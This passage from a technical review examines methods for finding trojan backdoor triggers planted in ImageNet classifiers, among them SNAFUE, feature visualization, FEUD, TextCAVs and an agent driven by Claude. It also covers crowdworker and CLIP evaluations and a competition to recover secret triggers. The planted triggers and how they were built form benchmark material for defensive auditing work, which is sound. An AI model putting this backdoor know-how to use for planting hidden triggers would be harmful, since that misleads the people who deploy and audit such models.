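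| Weight *w* | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | |

Patch B happens to contain grass. Suppose the pool contains photographs of a fork, with the embedding (5, 3, 1), and a lawn, with the embedding (1, 1, 5). The program compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have no active neurons in common. Without weights, patch B is more similar to the lawn (0.88) than to the fork (0.78). With weights, it is more similar to the fork (0.98) than to the lawn (0.26).

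The patch weights *h* are 1, 0.5 and 0, but as the formulas are written, their only effect is to remove patch C, whose weight is 0. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of an embedding, so halving patch B's embedding leaves its similarity to every photograph unchanged. Unless the code scales the embeddings in some other order, a patch that barely works influences the choice of the 300 images as much as the best one does.

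The neuron weights have a weakness too, because they emphasize whatever the patches share, whether or not it fools the network. If the generator tends to give all its patches the same soft background, the neurons that respond to that background keep a high weight.

### What SNAFUE finds in an ordinary network

Casper and colleagues tried SNAFUE on a ResNet18, which is smaller than the ResNet50 and had no planted trojans. They began with nine copy/paste attacks designed by hand in three earlier papers. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine pairs of classes, usually with features similar to those in the original attacks. Average success was between 24% and 41% for six of the pairs and between 67% and 93% for the other three, which were easier because each patch had to fool the network on only one photograph.

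They then ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Some of the flaws it found have an obvious source in the training data, such as cats making the network mistake envelopes for cartons. Others are odder, such as red or orange cars making it classify images as fiddler crabs. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs. Patches cut from the middle of target-class pictures did better, at 10.4%. But a piece of a carton making an envelope look like a carton reveals nothing new, and SNAFUE discards images that resemble the target class, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

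Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. The team tried to make the network classify ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related object, and only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. In their most successful case, which made the network classify suits as traffic lights, the synthetic patches worked 99% of the time and the natural patches, which had orange circles, worked 23% of the time. A natural patch can therefore be much less effective than a synthetic patch with a similar embedding.

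The trojans' target classes are mostly unrelated to the photographs too, since Casper's team chose them at random. A search for a trigger can still succeed, because at least one natural object is known to trigger the misclassification in a trojaned network. In an ordinary network, there may be no real object that reliably causes a suit to be classified as a traffic light, in which case no search could find one.

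### Where SNAFUE fails

Casper and colleagues tested the search directly on the trojaned network. They put the real triggers of the four patch trojans into the pool, so the correct answer was always available. SNAFUE returned the trigger among its ten images for only two of the four trojans.

They don't say which two or why, but the filter in step 4 may be part of the reason. The smiley and clownfish patches work in any image, so the network may well output "bullfrog" for the smiley alone. If it does, the program discards the smiley as a picture that looks like a bullfrog. The green star and the strawberry should pass the filter because they work only together with a wallet or a red wolf. This would account for exactly two failures, though the real cause could be different.

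The same filter could discard useful images when the trigger is a natural feature. The network labels about 31% of pictures with forks "cicada", so "cicada" is among its top ten labels for at least that many. If the fork pictures in the pool behave similarly, the program discards about a third of them or more, the ones in which the fork has the strongest effect. Ranking the images with a clean copy of the network would remove real cicadas and keep the forks.

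When Casper and colleagues varied the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64, the final natural patches worked about equally well, probably because the synthetic ones were largely redundant. Using only a few saves compute, but if those few miss the fork, the next fifty may miss it too. Testing more natural images in step 5 did improve the results.

The rest of the known failures concern what the ten images look like:

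- **The target class in another form.** To turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant, SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter.
- **No common theme.** For one pair of classes, damselfly and dragonfly, the images had little visual similarity.
- **Too many common themes.** For two breeds of dog, the redbone and the vizsla, several images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

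The team also tried to automate this last step of interpretation, but people were clearly better at it. The BLIP model wrote a caption for each image, and ChatGPT summarized what the captions had in common. This worked for sets of images showing cats or children. For black-and-white birds it gave only "birds", omitting the coloring the network was responding to, and it found no clear theme in a set of images with parallel stripes.

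## How well people identified the triggers

Casper and colleagues showed images from the nine synthesis tools to 1,000 crowdworkers, in ten groups of 100, to test whether the tools helped people find trojans. Nine groups each saw the images from a different tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Every survey had the same correct answers, so the team let each person take only one.

### The questions

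Each survey asked one question about each of the twelve trojans. Each question showed the ten images that the tool had made for that trojan (90 for the tenth group) and asked which of eight options they resembled. The options were pictures for the patch and style trojans, such as the smiley emoji, and words for the natural-feature trojans, such as "fork". A thirteenth question, with an unambiguous image, checked whether people were paying attention, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who failed it.

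The team picked seven wrong options, or distractors, that were similar to the trigger in color or meaning, aiming for moderate difficulty. This choice affects every score. Suppose a tool's images for the fork trojan show something thin and metallic. If the distractors are fruit, nearly everyone will answer "fork", but if they are other cutlery, many people won't. The scores are well suited to comparing tools, because all ten groups chose from the same options, but they are less useful for judging how recognizable the triggers were in absolute terms.

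The identification rate is the share of participants who chose the true trigger. Uniform guessing gives 12.5%.

### Rates by tool and type of trojan

The table gives average identification rates in percent. Each of the three middle columns averages the published rates for four trojans.

| Images from | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
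| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, target neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, target neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

TABOR and both Fourier versions of feature visualization showed no convincing sign of success. RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and CPPN visualization of the target neuron did best, though none reached an average of 50% correct answers. RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE scored lower than RFLA-Perturb, which Casper and colleagues found the most effective of the seven existing tools.

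The four style trojans lowered the averages considerably. No tool was generally effective on them, and people using the four leading tools scored between 6% and 13%, no better than guessing. Without these trojans, RFLA-Perturb would average 65%, RFLA-Gen 56%, and SNAFUE and target-neuron CPPN visualization 53% each. So the finding that no tool got people past 50% on average depends on a third of the trojans being style trojans.

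In their report on the 2024 competition, Casper and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure on styles, and both could be true. Current techniques may have great difficulty interpreting style triggers, or these triggers may be too hard for crowdworkers to interpret at all. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody tested whether people could identify the right style from good pictures of it, such as photographs the team had repainted in the texture of jellybeans.

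People identified the natural-feature trojans more often than the others, even though these fooled the network least often. Averaged over the nine single tools, the identification rate was 40% for natural features, 33% for patches and 14% for styles. The format of the options may account for some of this difference, because any fork-like shape matches the word "fork", but fewer shapes match a picture of one particular clownfish.

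After seeing the adversarial patches, 90% of participants chose "fork", even though the search that produces the patches may favor textures over a realistic fork. Few participants identified the other natural features with the same tool, with 1% correct for the apple, 3% for the sandwich and 6% for the donut.

### Hits and misses

Such extremes are common in the individual rates, again in percent:

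| Trigger | TABOR | Fourier, inner | Fourier, target | CPPN, inner | CPPN, target | Adv. patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 12 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 97 | 26 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 70 |
| Clownfish | 15 | 24 | 19 | 64 | 75 | 54 | 93 | 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Green star | 4 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 73 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Strawberry | 47 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 10 | 69 | 9 | 35 |
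| Jaguar | 28 | 30 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Elephant skin | 32 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| Jellybeans | 45 | 26 | 14 | 18 | 1 | 33 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wood grain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| Fork | 1 | 6 | 10 | 39 | 83 | 90 | 98 | 1 | 71 | 88 |
| Apple | 8 | 6 | 4 | 47 | 69 | 1 | 61 | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Sandwich | 12 | 10 | 11 | 29 | 25 | 3 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
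| Donut | 13 | 7 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 61 | 86 | 45 | 45 |

RFLA-Gen averaged 42%, but its results varied widely between trojans. Everyone who saw its images identified the sandwich, almost everyone identified the apple, and only 1% identified the fork. With the closely related RFLA-Perturb, 98% identified the fork. Casper and colleagues say it is difficult to predict which tool will succeed on which trojan.

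They take this as an argument for using several tools at once. The group that saw images from all nine tools did have the highest average, 49%, but RFLA-Perturb's average was 47%, and the team notes that the difference is not statistically significant.

The combination did not beat the best single tool on any of the twelve trojans. For the smiley, 97% of people were right after seeing only the target-neuron CPPN images, compared with 70% of those who also saw the other eighty images. Someone who knew the best tool for each trojan would have averaged 72%, although that figure is slightly high because the best of nine noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. The combination seems to help by protecting users from choosing a bad tool, but the useless images it adds make triggers harder to identify. The team didn't test a smaller set, such as the four leading tools without TABOR and the Fourier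 images.

### What 100 people can settle

If 100 people guess uniformly among eight options, the average number of right answers is 12.5, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.125 × 0.875) = 3.3

A rate between about 6% and 19% is therefore unremarkable for a group of people who are guessing. When the true rate is *p*, the standard error of one entry in the table is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), which reaches its maximum of 5 percentage points at *p* = 0.5. Casper's team doesn't say how many people failed the attention check or whether it replaced them. If a group shrank to 90 people, the maximum standard error would rise only to 5.3 points. Sampling noise can't explain a gap between 98% and 1%.

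For each of the leading tools, the average over all twelve trojans has a standard error of about 1 point, assuming that a person's answers to different questions are independent. The average is 48.8% for the combination and 47.5% for RFLA-Perturb. This 1.3-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. Suppose that on each question a share *r* of people recognize the trigger and everyone else guesses uniformly. Then for the combination

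*r* + (1 − *r*)/8 = 0.49

which gives *r* = 0.42. By the same calculation, RFLA-Perturb's 47% corresponds to about 39% recognition and TABOR's 18% to about 6%.

This correction is rough, because the people who didn't recognize the trigger weren't guessing uniformly. Of the table's 108 entries for the nine single tools, 26 are 5% or less, and five of those are zero. Uniform guessing would produce about one entry of 5% or less, and the chance that none of 100 uniform guessers picks the right option is about 1 in 600,000. In these cases, the images must have drawn people toward wrong options. For someone using the tool to look for a flaw, this is worse than an image that suggests nothing. The published scores give only the share of right answers, so they don't show which wrong options people chose.

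### What twelve trojans can't settle

The survey is less conclusive than its large groups make it look. RFLA-Perturb beat RFLA-Gen by about 6 points on average. Sampling of participants contributes a standard error of only about 1.4 points to that gap, so RFLA-Perturb would almost certainly win again if another 200 people saw the same images.

It might not win on twelve new trojans. It led by 97 points on the fork and 83 on the clownfish, and trailed by 59 on the strawberry and 35 on the apple. The twelve differences have a standard deviation of 46 points. If the trojans were a random sample, the standard error of the average difference would be

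46 / √12 = 13 points

which is twice the size of the gap itself. With 10,000 people in each group instead of 100, the 1.4 points would shrink to 0.14, while the 13 would hardly change. Only more trojans can reduce it.

RFLA-Perturb's average has the same problem. Its rates vary so much between trojans that a rough 95% interval for its average on similar new trojans runs from 24% to 71%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between the leading tools and the Fourier visualizations, but it could change the order among the leading tools.

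Even this calculation is generous, because the twelve trojans are not a random sample. The team planted them all in one network and chose triggers that the public would recognize easily. Each group also judged only one set of ten images per trojan, so the survey doesn't show how much a tool's score would change if someone ran the tool again. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be sensitive to the survey's design and to the small number of trojans.

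### When noise gets the right answer

Scoring above the 12.5% expected by chance isn't enough to show that a tool works. TABOR's images look essentially like random noise, yet people using them averaged 18%. If 100 people guessed uniformly on all twelve questions, their average would have a standard deviation of just under 1 percentage point. TABOR's average is about six standard deviations above chance, which would count as overwhelming evidence by the usual tests that the tool works.

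Casper and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format is responsible. People had to pick one of eight options, and a noisy pattern may happen to look more like the right one than like the other seven. For example, if the noise for the jellybean trojan were speckled with many colors, and jellybeans were the only option with a similar texture, most people would choose jellybeans without having seen any in the image. In the survey, 45% of the people who saw TABOR's images chose jellybeans. A "none of these" option would have let them reject the images.

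Accidental matches seem especially likely with the style trojans. TABOR had the highest average of any tool on them, 27%, and for the jaguar style the three highest rates belong to TABOR and the two Fourier visualizations, the least successful tools overall. Noise is a kind of texture, so it may resemble one of the style pictures by accident, whereas an image of a definite object leads people to choose the option that looks most like that object. Some of the noise may also contain a real trace of the style, and the rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

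Distractors with similar colors reduce the bias but can't remove it, because textures with the same colors may still differ in how much they look like noise.

### The missing controls

One way to measure the bias would be to ask another group the same questions without any images. Some options are more appealing than others, because they are familiar, stand out on the page, or are the one that all the distractors seem to vary. If a share *b* of people choose the trigger with no images to look at, a better estimate of recognition is

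*r* = (*x* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *x* is the identification rate. With *b* = 0.125, this is the correction for uniform guessing. If 30% of people picked the jellybeans without any images, TABOR's 45% would correspond to 21% recognition rather than 37%.

To check for accidental resemblance, the team could have run each tool on the original, unpoisoned network with the same target class. These images would have the tool's usual look and whatever the network normally associates with the class, but no influence from the trojan. If 45% of people still chose jellybeans, the trojan would have contributed nothing to the score. A control without images wouldn't detect accidental resemblance, because there would be nothing for the options to resemble.

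This second control would also detect associations the network would have without a trojan. The apple trojan's target class is "bucket", and some ordinary ImageNet photographs of buckets may well show buckets of apples. A tool could then produce apples for a network with no trojan, and the benchmark would count them as a success. The team chose target classes at random, which makes such pairs unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

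Casper and colleagues describe ten surveys, one for each tool and one for the tools combined, so neither control was among them. The highest scores would probably hold up against a control. Between 96% and 100% of people identified the sandwich trigger from the images made by RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE, and they were unlikely to guess a sandwich from the target class, cellphone. Middling scores, such as TABOR's 47% for the strawberry or the 35% for the jaguar from the target-neuron Fourier images, are harder to trust without a control.

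### CLIP as a substitute for people

Surveying people is expensive, and a developer can't recruit 100 new participants to test each small change to a tool. Casper's team therefore gave the same questions to CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar lists.

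To answer a question, the team computed the cosine similarity between a synthesized image and each of the eight options, multiplied it by a constant *c*, and converted the results into probabilities:

confidence in option *k* = exp(*c* × *s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*c* × *s*ⱼ)

where *s*ₖ is the similarity to option *k*. When the options were pictures, the image network processed both sides. When they were words, the text network handled the options. The constant turns small differences in similarity into large differences in confidence. If *c* is 100, for example, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "fork" and 0.22 to each of the other seven options, the confidence in "fork" is 74%. If the 0.25 belongs to one of the distractors instead, the confidence in "fork" falls to 4%.

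For most tools, CLIP's score was its confidence in the right option, averaged over the ten images. For the two tools that visualize inner neurons, the team used only the image CLIP classified most confidently, because each of the ten images came from a different neuron.

Across all nine tools and twelve trojans, CLIP averaged 13%, compared with 29% for people. Its average for a single tool never exceeded 21%. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials would remain the best standard until automated methods improved.

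The two figures measure different things, though. The human figure is the share of answers that were correct, while CLIP's is the average probability it assigned to the right option. If CLIP assigned 30% to the right option on every image and 10% to each of the other seven, it would score 30% despite ranking the right option first every time. A person with the same slight preference would pick the right option and count as fully correct. People could also look at all ten images together. If two showed a clear fork and the other eight were unclear, many people would answer "fork", but CLIP's score would average in the eight unclear images. The share of questions on which CLIP ranked the right option first would have been a fairer comparison.

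Still, the scoring can't be the whole explanation. A judge with no information would spread its confidence evenly and score 12.5%. CLIP's average was below that for eight of the twelve triggers, including 3% for the fork and under 1% for wood grain, because it was often confident in a wrong option. More than half of its total score came from two triggers, the sandwich (54% on average) and the clownfish (39%). This may be the forced-choice problem again, if CLIP happens to match odd synthetic images more closely to "sandwich" than to the distractors. Controls would have been easy to run, because CLIP can judge images from a clean network without recruiting participants.

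### Newer models as judges

CLIP dates from 2021, and multimodal models have improved a lot since. Developers could show a current model all ten images at once and ask which option they resemble, which is much closer to what the participants did. The twelve triggers have been public since 2023, so a model's training data might include the pairing of "bullfrog" with a smiley. A fair test would have to withhold the target class or use new trojans.

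*From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a related test that used five multimodal models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to look for triggers in ordinary input pictures. The researchers took 100 pictures from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of small everyday images, and poisoned between 10% and 17% of them. They asked every model whether each picture contained anything suspicious that might be a trigger, then took a majority vote. The prompt listed examples such as stickers, unnatural makeup and grainy textures.

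This task is easier than the synthesis tools' task, because someone has already supplied pictures that contain the trigger. Accuracy would also be a misleading score, because a model that labeled every picture clean would be right 83% to 90% of the time while finding no triggers.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

A newer approach replaces the whole procedure of making images and asking people about them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that investigates a vision model directly. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, controls it. Given a model that detects some object, such as a bird, it works in rounds:

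1. The agent looks up the ImageNet photographs that the model scores highest and proposes features that might explain the scores, such as a beach in the background.
2. It tests these ideas by generating new pictures or editing existing ones, for example by moving the same bird to a forest, and running the model on them.
3. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them.
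4. If the model's scores don't separate the two sets well enough, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round.

Most runs ended within two to four rounds, and the limit was ten. A full ten-round run cost about $3.

To test SAIA, Li's team made 130 models with known flaws. Each model combines an existing object detector with a second program that checks for the planted attribute, whereas Casper's team trained its trojans into a network. For example, if the planted attribute is a beach, the program lowers the detector's score when the picture shows a bird but no beach. The planted attributes include colors, materials, settings, and the age or gender of the person holding or wearing the object.

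SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better in later rounds, and better than descriptions from a similar agent that never checked its conclusions. SAIA's advantage was modest when GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true flaw. For strongly planted flaws, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of the three rival methods 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

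Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted attributes each. In five, the score was high only if both attributes were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of these five, and the agent without the self-check never identified both. In the other five models, either attribute was enough for a high score, and SAIA found both in only one. The researchers think the agent probably stopped looking once it had found one attribute, but in three of these five models it found neither. For the bench that could be either wooden or on a beach, it concluded that the model gave high scores to traditional park benches in natural settings, which are often wooden.

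The green star trojan has the "both" structure because it needs a star and a wallet, and SAIA's four out of five is encouraging for flaws of that kind. But trojans would be harder for SAIA in other ways. No ImageNet photograph has the smiley pasted on it, so the agent would have to come up with a smiley by itself, and nothing about bullfrogs would suggest one. A planted beach is easier to find because it raises the score of pictures that already show a bird, so the highest-scoring photographs are likely to show beaches and the agent can start from there. Li's team saw a milder version of this problem when it planted flaws that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. SAIA described these models less accurately, and the researchers suspect that the language model's own associations limited the ideas it tried.

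Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, so these results probably understate what such an agent could do now. An agent could get its first ideas from synthesized images instead of photographs, then test each one. If it suspected that forks were the trigger, it could generate pictures of forks and discard the idea if the network didn't label them "cicada". The survey participants couldn't run this check. For the fork trojan, 99 of the 100 people who saw RFLA-Gen's images gave an answer that the check would probably have ruled out.

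## Later methods tested on the same trojans

The best score in the 2023 survey, 49%, became the mark to beat in a public competition on the same network. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 in connection with SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL set two challenges:

- **Beat the record.** For each of the twelve published trojans, entrants submitted ten images, or other material such as captions, that a program had produced. The organizers then surveyed 100 new participants, who again chose from eight options. The prize was $4,000.
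- **Name the secret triggers.** Entrants had one guess at each of the four undisclosed natural-feature triggers and could use any means to find it. The correct guessers split $1,000 per trojan.

Entrants to the first challenge had to submit code that reproduced their images, and the organizers rejected work that relied entirely on someone else's off-the-shelf code. Four entries with new methods qualified. Two used only the trojaned network, and the other two compared it with a clean one.

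### Methods that use only the trojaned network

Prototype Generation is a form of feature visualization that adjusts pixels directly. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, described the original version:

1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class about the same probability.
2. Raise the target class's raw score, with a small penalty on differences between neighboring pixels.
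3. Throughout, rotate, resize and shift the picture at random, as in other feature visualization.

This is a weak prior, meaning that the method rules out few kinds of picture. A stronger one would make the pictures easier to recognize, but it could also add plausible details that the network never learned. The researchers tried 125 combinations of the random transformations and kept the one whose pictures activated the network's layers most like real photographs of the class. On a ResNet18 without trojans, the activations for a generated picture had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the average activations for its class, compared with 0.50 for a single photograph of that class and 0.41 for a photograph of another class.

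That goal fits trojans poorly, because a picture that activates the network like a typical cicada photograph will probably show a cicada. In the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow found that strong natural features crowded out the triggers. They added a diversity term, which rewards a batch of pictures for showing different features, and replaced the raw score with a cosine similarity.

Casper and colleagues don't specify which vectors the similarity compares. If they are the penultimate-layer activations and the class's weights, the change might help the search find features with smaller weights. Suppose "cicada" has a weight of 0.6 on an insect neuron and 0.3 on a fork neuron. A picture with activations of 10 and 0 has a raw score of 6, and so does one with activations of 8 and 4. The cosine similarity is 0.89 for the first picture and 1 for the second, so a search that maximizes it would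 favor the picture that includes the fork.

The class's natural features still dominated many of the pictures. The two researchers thought the method would probably need larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make it hard to use for trojan detection at scale.

The other entry in this group, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It has three stages:

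1. **Estimate.** Optimize a patch that makes the network output the target class, much as for an ordinary adversarial patch. Extra terms discourage graininess, encourage contrast and penalize resemblance to the target class. In the code by Moore and Shriver, the user supplies five pictures of the target class for this last penalty.
2. **Describe.** Run a captioning program that uses CLIP on the patch.
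3. **Redraw.** Give the patch and the caption to a diffusion model, which shifts the patch toward the realistic pictures it learned from.

The code makes patches of 64×64 pixels by default, the same size as the planted ones. Someone looking for an unknown trojan would not know what size to use.

### Methods that compare the network with a clean one

Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by finetuning a pretrained ImageNet network, and similar networks without the trojans are easy to download. Two entries used one of these trojan-free networks as a reference.

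*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) adapts TCAV, the concept-scoring method, so that users can describe a concept in words instead of supplying example pictures. It does this using CLIP's shared representation of images and text.

The method first trains a linear map *M* from CLIP's representation of a photograph to the activations that the same photograph produces in the network's penultimate layer. It also trains a map *N* in the other direction. If *e* is CLIP's representation and *a* is the list of activations, the training minimizes

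‖*M*(*e*) − *a*‖² + ‖*N*(*a*) − *e*‖² + round-trip errors

A photograph has both an *e* and an *a*, but a word has only an *e* because the network can't process text. The round-trip errors therefore include words, whose representations should change little when the maps take them into the network's space and back.

After training, the concept vector for a word *c*, such as "fork", is *v* = *M*(*e*_c). The network's sensitivity is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of *v*. From the penultimate layer, the score is a weighted sum of activations, so the rate is simply

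*S*_c = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the weight from neuron *j* to the class. Testing another word therefore takes almost no computation and no pictures.

In an ordinary network, the concepts with the highest sensitivity mostly describe the class itself. For "bucket", Nicolson and colleagues found crab buckets, diaper pails and laundry baskets near the top. To find a trojan, the competition entry computed sensitivities for both the trojaned network and the clean one, and ranked concepts by the difference. The following invented numbers for "cicada" show the effect:

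| Concept | Clean network | Trojaned network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect wings | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Tree bark | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| Fork | 0.1 | 2.0 | +1.9 |

In the trojaned network alone, the fork ranks last of the three. By difference, it ranks first.

The method can only rank words on its list. A language model wrote the list by naming words related to each ImageNet class, which could easily produce "fork" but might not produce "smiley emoji". But a person can add words at any time and test them immediately. The entry showed survey participants the top five concepts for each trojan, so they read words instead of looking at images.

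Nicolson's team later tested the method on chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that a network could learn to use the device as a shortcut. For the collapsed-lung class, 44 of the 50 top-ranked sentences mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of 50 for a network trained on the full data. Without this comparison, a reader could not tell how many such sentences were normal.

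RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, modifies RFLA-Gen, which finetunes an image generator to produce adversarial patches. It adds a loss that discourages patches from looking like the target class, and it uses a clean network to look for side effects of the poisoning. A network that has learned to label forks as cicadas may also confuse cicadas with fork-like classes, such as spatulas. If the poisoned network confuses cicadas with spatulas and the clean one doesn't, the trigger may look like a spatula.

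For natural-feature trojans, the program checks whether the network's label for a patch is one of these newly confused classes. It also scores every patch by how confidently the network predicts the target class when the patch is in a photograph, and picks the best patches from several training runs. Choosing among several generators might prevent a failure like RFLA-Gen's on the fork, but the competition did not test the parts of the method separately.

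### The survey results

RFLA-Gen2 won with a record average, so it scored above 49%, though Casper and colleagues don't give the exact figure in the text of their report. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. No entry matched or beat another in every respect, so even the last-placed one presumably beat the winner on some trojans.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on trojans, gives FEUD's full results. The table compares FEUD's identification rates, in percent, with those of the plain adversarial patch from the 2023 survey.

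| Trigger | FEUD's caption, shortened | Adversarial patch | FEUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Yellow object with a face | 26 | 82 |
| Clownfish | Clownfish in the water | 54 | 92 |
| Green star | Green star-shaped object | 63 | 45 |
| Strawberry | Piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 49 | 17 |
| Jaguar | Dog in the grass with a toy | 22 | 13 |
| Elephant skin | Plate of food with a banana | 3 | 5 |
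| Jellybeans | Dog in a basket with a cake | 33 | 27 |
| Wood grain | Birds on a tree branch | 14 | 5 |
| Fork | Fork on a plate | 90 | 85 |
| Apple | Hands holding a blue and green object | 1 | 3 |
| Sandwich | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 3 | 88 |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 6 | 76 |

FEUD averages 45%, below the 2023 record. TextCAVs and Prototype Generation ranked lower still, so only RFLA-Gen2 beat that record. But FEUD improves greatly on the 30% for adversarial patches, with most of the gain coming from the smiley, clownfish, sandwich and donut trojans. The redrawing stage is the obvious explanation, though FEUD's first stage also differs from the older method.

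People averaged 78% on the six trojans where FEUD's caption named the trigger or something very close to it, and 12%, about chance, on the other six. An auditor who didn't know the triggers couldn't tell which captions were right, because the wrong ones are just as definite. Casper and colleagues thought FEUD produced the most realistic images of any entry, but the diffusion model can also make a wrong guess look real, as when it produced a realistic bird for a wood grain trigger.

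The style trojans remained unsolved. FEUD averaged 12.5% on them, the same as uniform guessing, and Reese and colleagues report that most other entries also did poorly. Casper and colleagues leave open whether current techniques can't interpret such triggers or crowdworkers can't recognize them. For FEUD, the captions suggest that the technique failed. The caption describes a dog for the jaguar trojan, whose target class is a dog breed, and food for the elephant-skin trojan, whose target is ice cream. In both cases FEUD seems to have recovered something like the target class, despite its penalty, and lost the style before any participant saw the images. This evidence is only suggestive, because a captioning program might overlook a texture.

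All the entrants knew the twelve triggers while developing their methods. They could adjust the settings until the fork images looked like forks, and the code they submitted would still reproduce those images. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't adjust the settings this way.

### The secret triggers

The second challenge avoided this problem because only the organizers knew the answers. Entrants knew the four target classes and that each trigger was an object. A fifth entrant, Hieu Minh Nguyen, used the existing tool SNAFUE. The table gives everyone's guesses, with the correct ones in bold.

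| Trigger | Target class | Success rate | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | TextCAVs | FEUD | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | **Spoon** | **Spoon** | **Spoon** | **Spoon** | **Wooden spoon** |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Barrel | **Carrot** | **Carrot** | Basket | **Carrot** |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | White dog | **Chair** | **Chair** | **Chair** | **Chair** |
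| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | **Potted plant** | **Potted plant** | **Flowerpot** |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four trojans, Prototype Generation and FEUD found three each, and SNAFUE found one, so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Four of the five entrants found the chair trojan, even though it was the weakest of the sixteen in the network and worked on fewer than one picture in five.

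These results look much better than the survey's, but the task was different. The survey participants saw a fixed set of images or captions and knew nothing about the network. The developers could make as many images as they liked, compare settings, test ideas on the network and use what they knew about how such trojans are made. For example, the four published natural-feature triggers are all categories in COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. Anyone who noticed this could have narrowed the search to about 80 objects, which include all four secret triggers, but it is unknown whether any entrant did so.

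The developers had no list of eight options, so they had to come up with answers such as "carrot" themselves. Luck can't explain 15 correct guesses out of 20, even with a shortlist of 80. All the secret triggers were of the type that people had identified most often in 2023, so the results don't show how the developers would have done on a hidden style.

Prototype Generation shows that a tool can be useful to experts even if its images mean little to non-experts. It ranked last with crowdworkers, but its developers used it to find three of the four secret triggers. In their only miss, they came close, guessing a Christmas tree instead of a potted plant.

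### When an auditor has no clean copy

Only the two entries that used a clean network found every secret trigger. This is weak evidence by itself that a clean network helps, because the other two new methods missed only one trigger each, and FEUD came second in the survey without using a clean network.

The wrong guesses are more informative. Three of the five involve familiar associations, since boxing gloves go with punching bags, and barrels and baskets are shaped rather like drums. An ordinary ImageNet network may well make the same associations. If so, comparing the two networks would have shown that these associations had nothing to do with the trojan.

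An auditor often won't have a suitable clean network. As Reese and colleagues note, many organizations get models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data. How much a comparison can help then depends on where the model came from:

- **The supplier finetuned a public model.** The auditor can download the original, provided the supplier says which one it was. This is the situation in the competition.
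- **The supplier trained the model from scratch.** No clean version exists. The auditor could use a different network with the same classes, since TextCAVs compares concepts and not individual neurons. But two independently trained networks also differ in many harmless ways, and the trigger would have to stand out among them.
- **The flaw was already in the original.** Both networks then respond to the trigger, and the difference is close to zero. The comparison hides the flaw.

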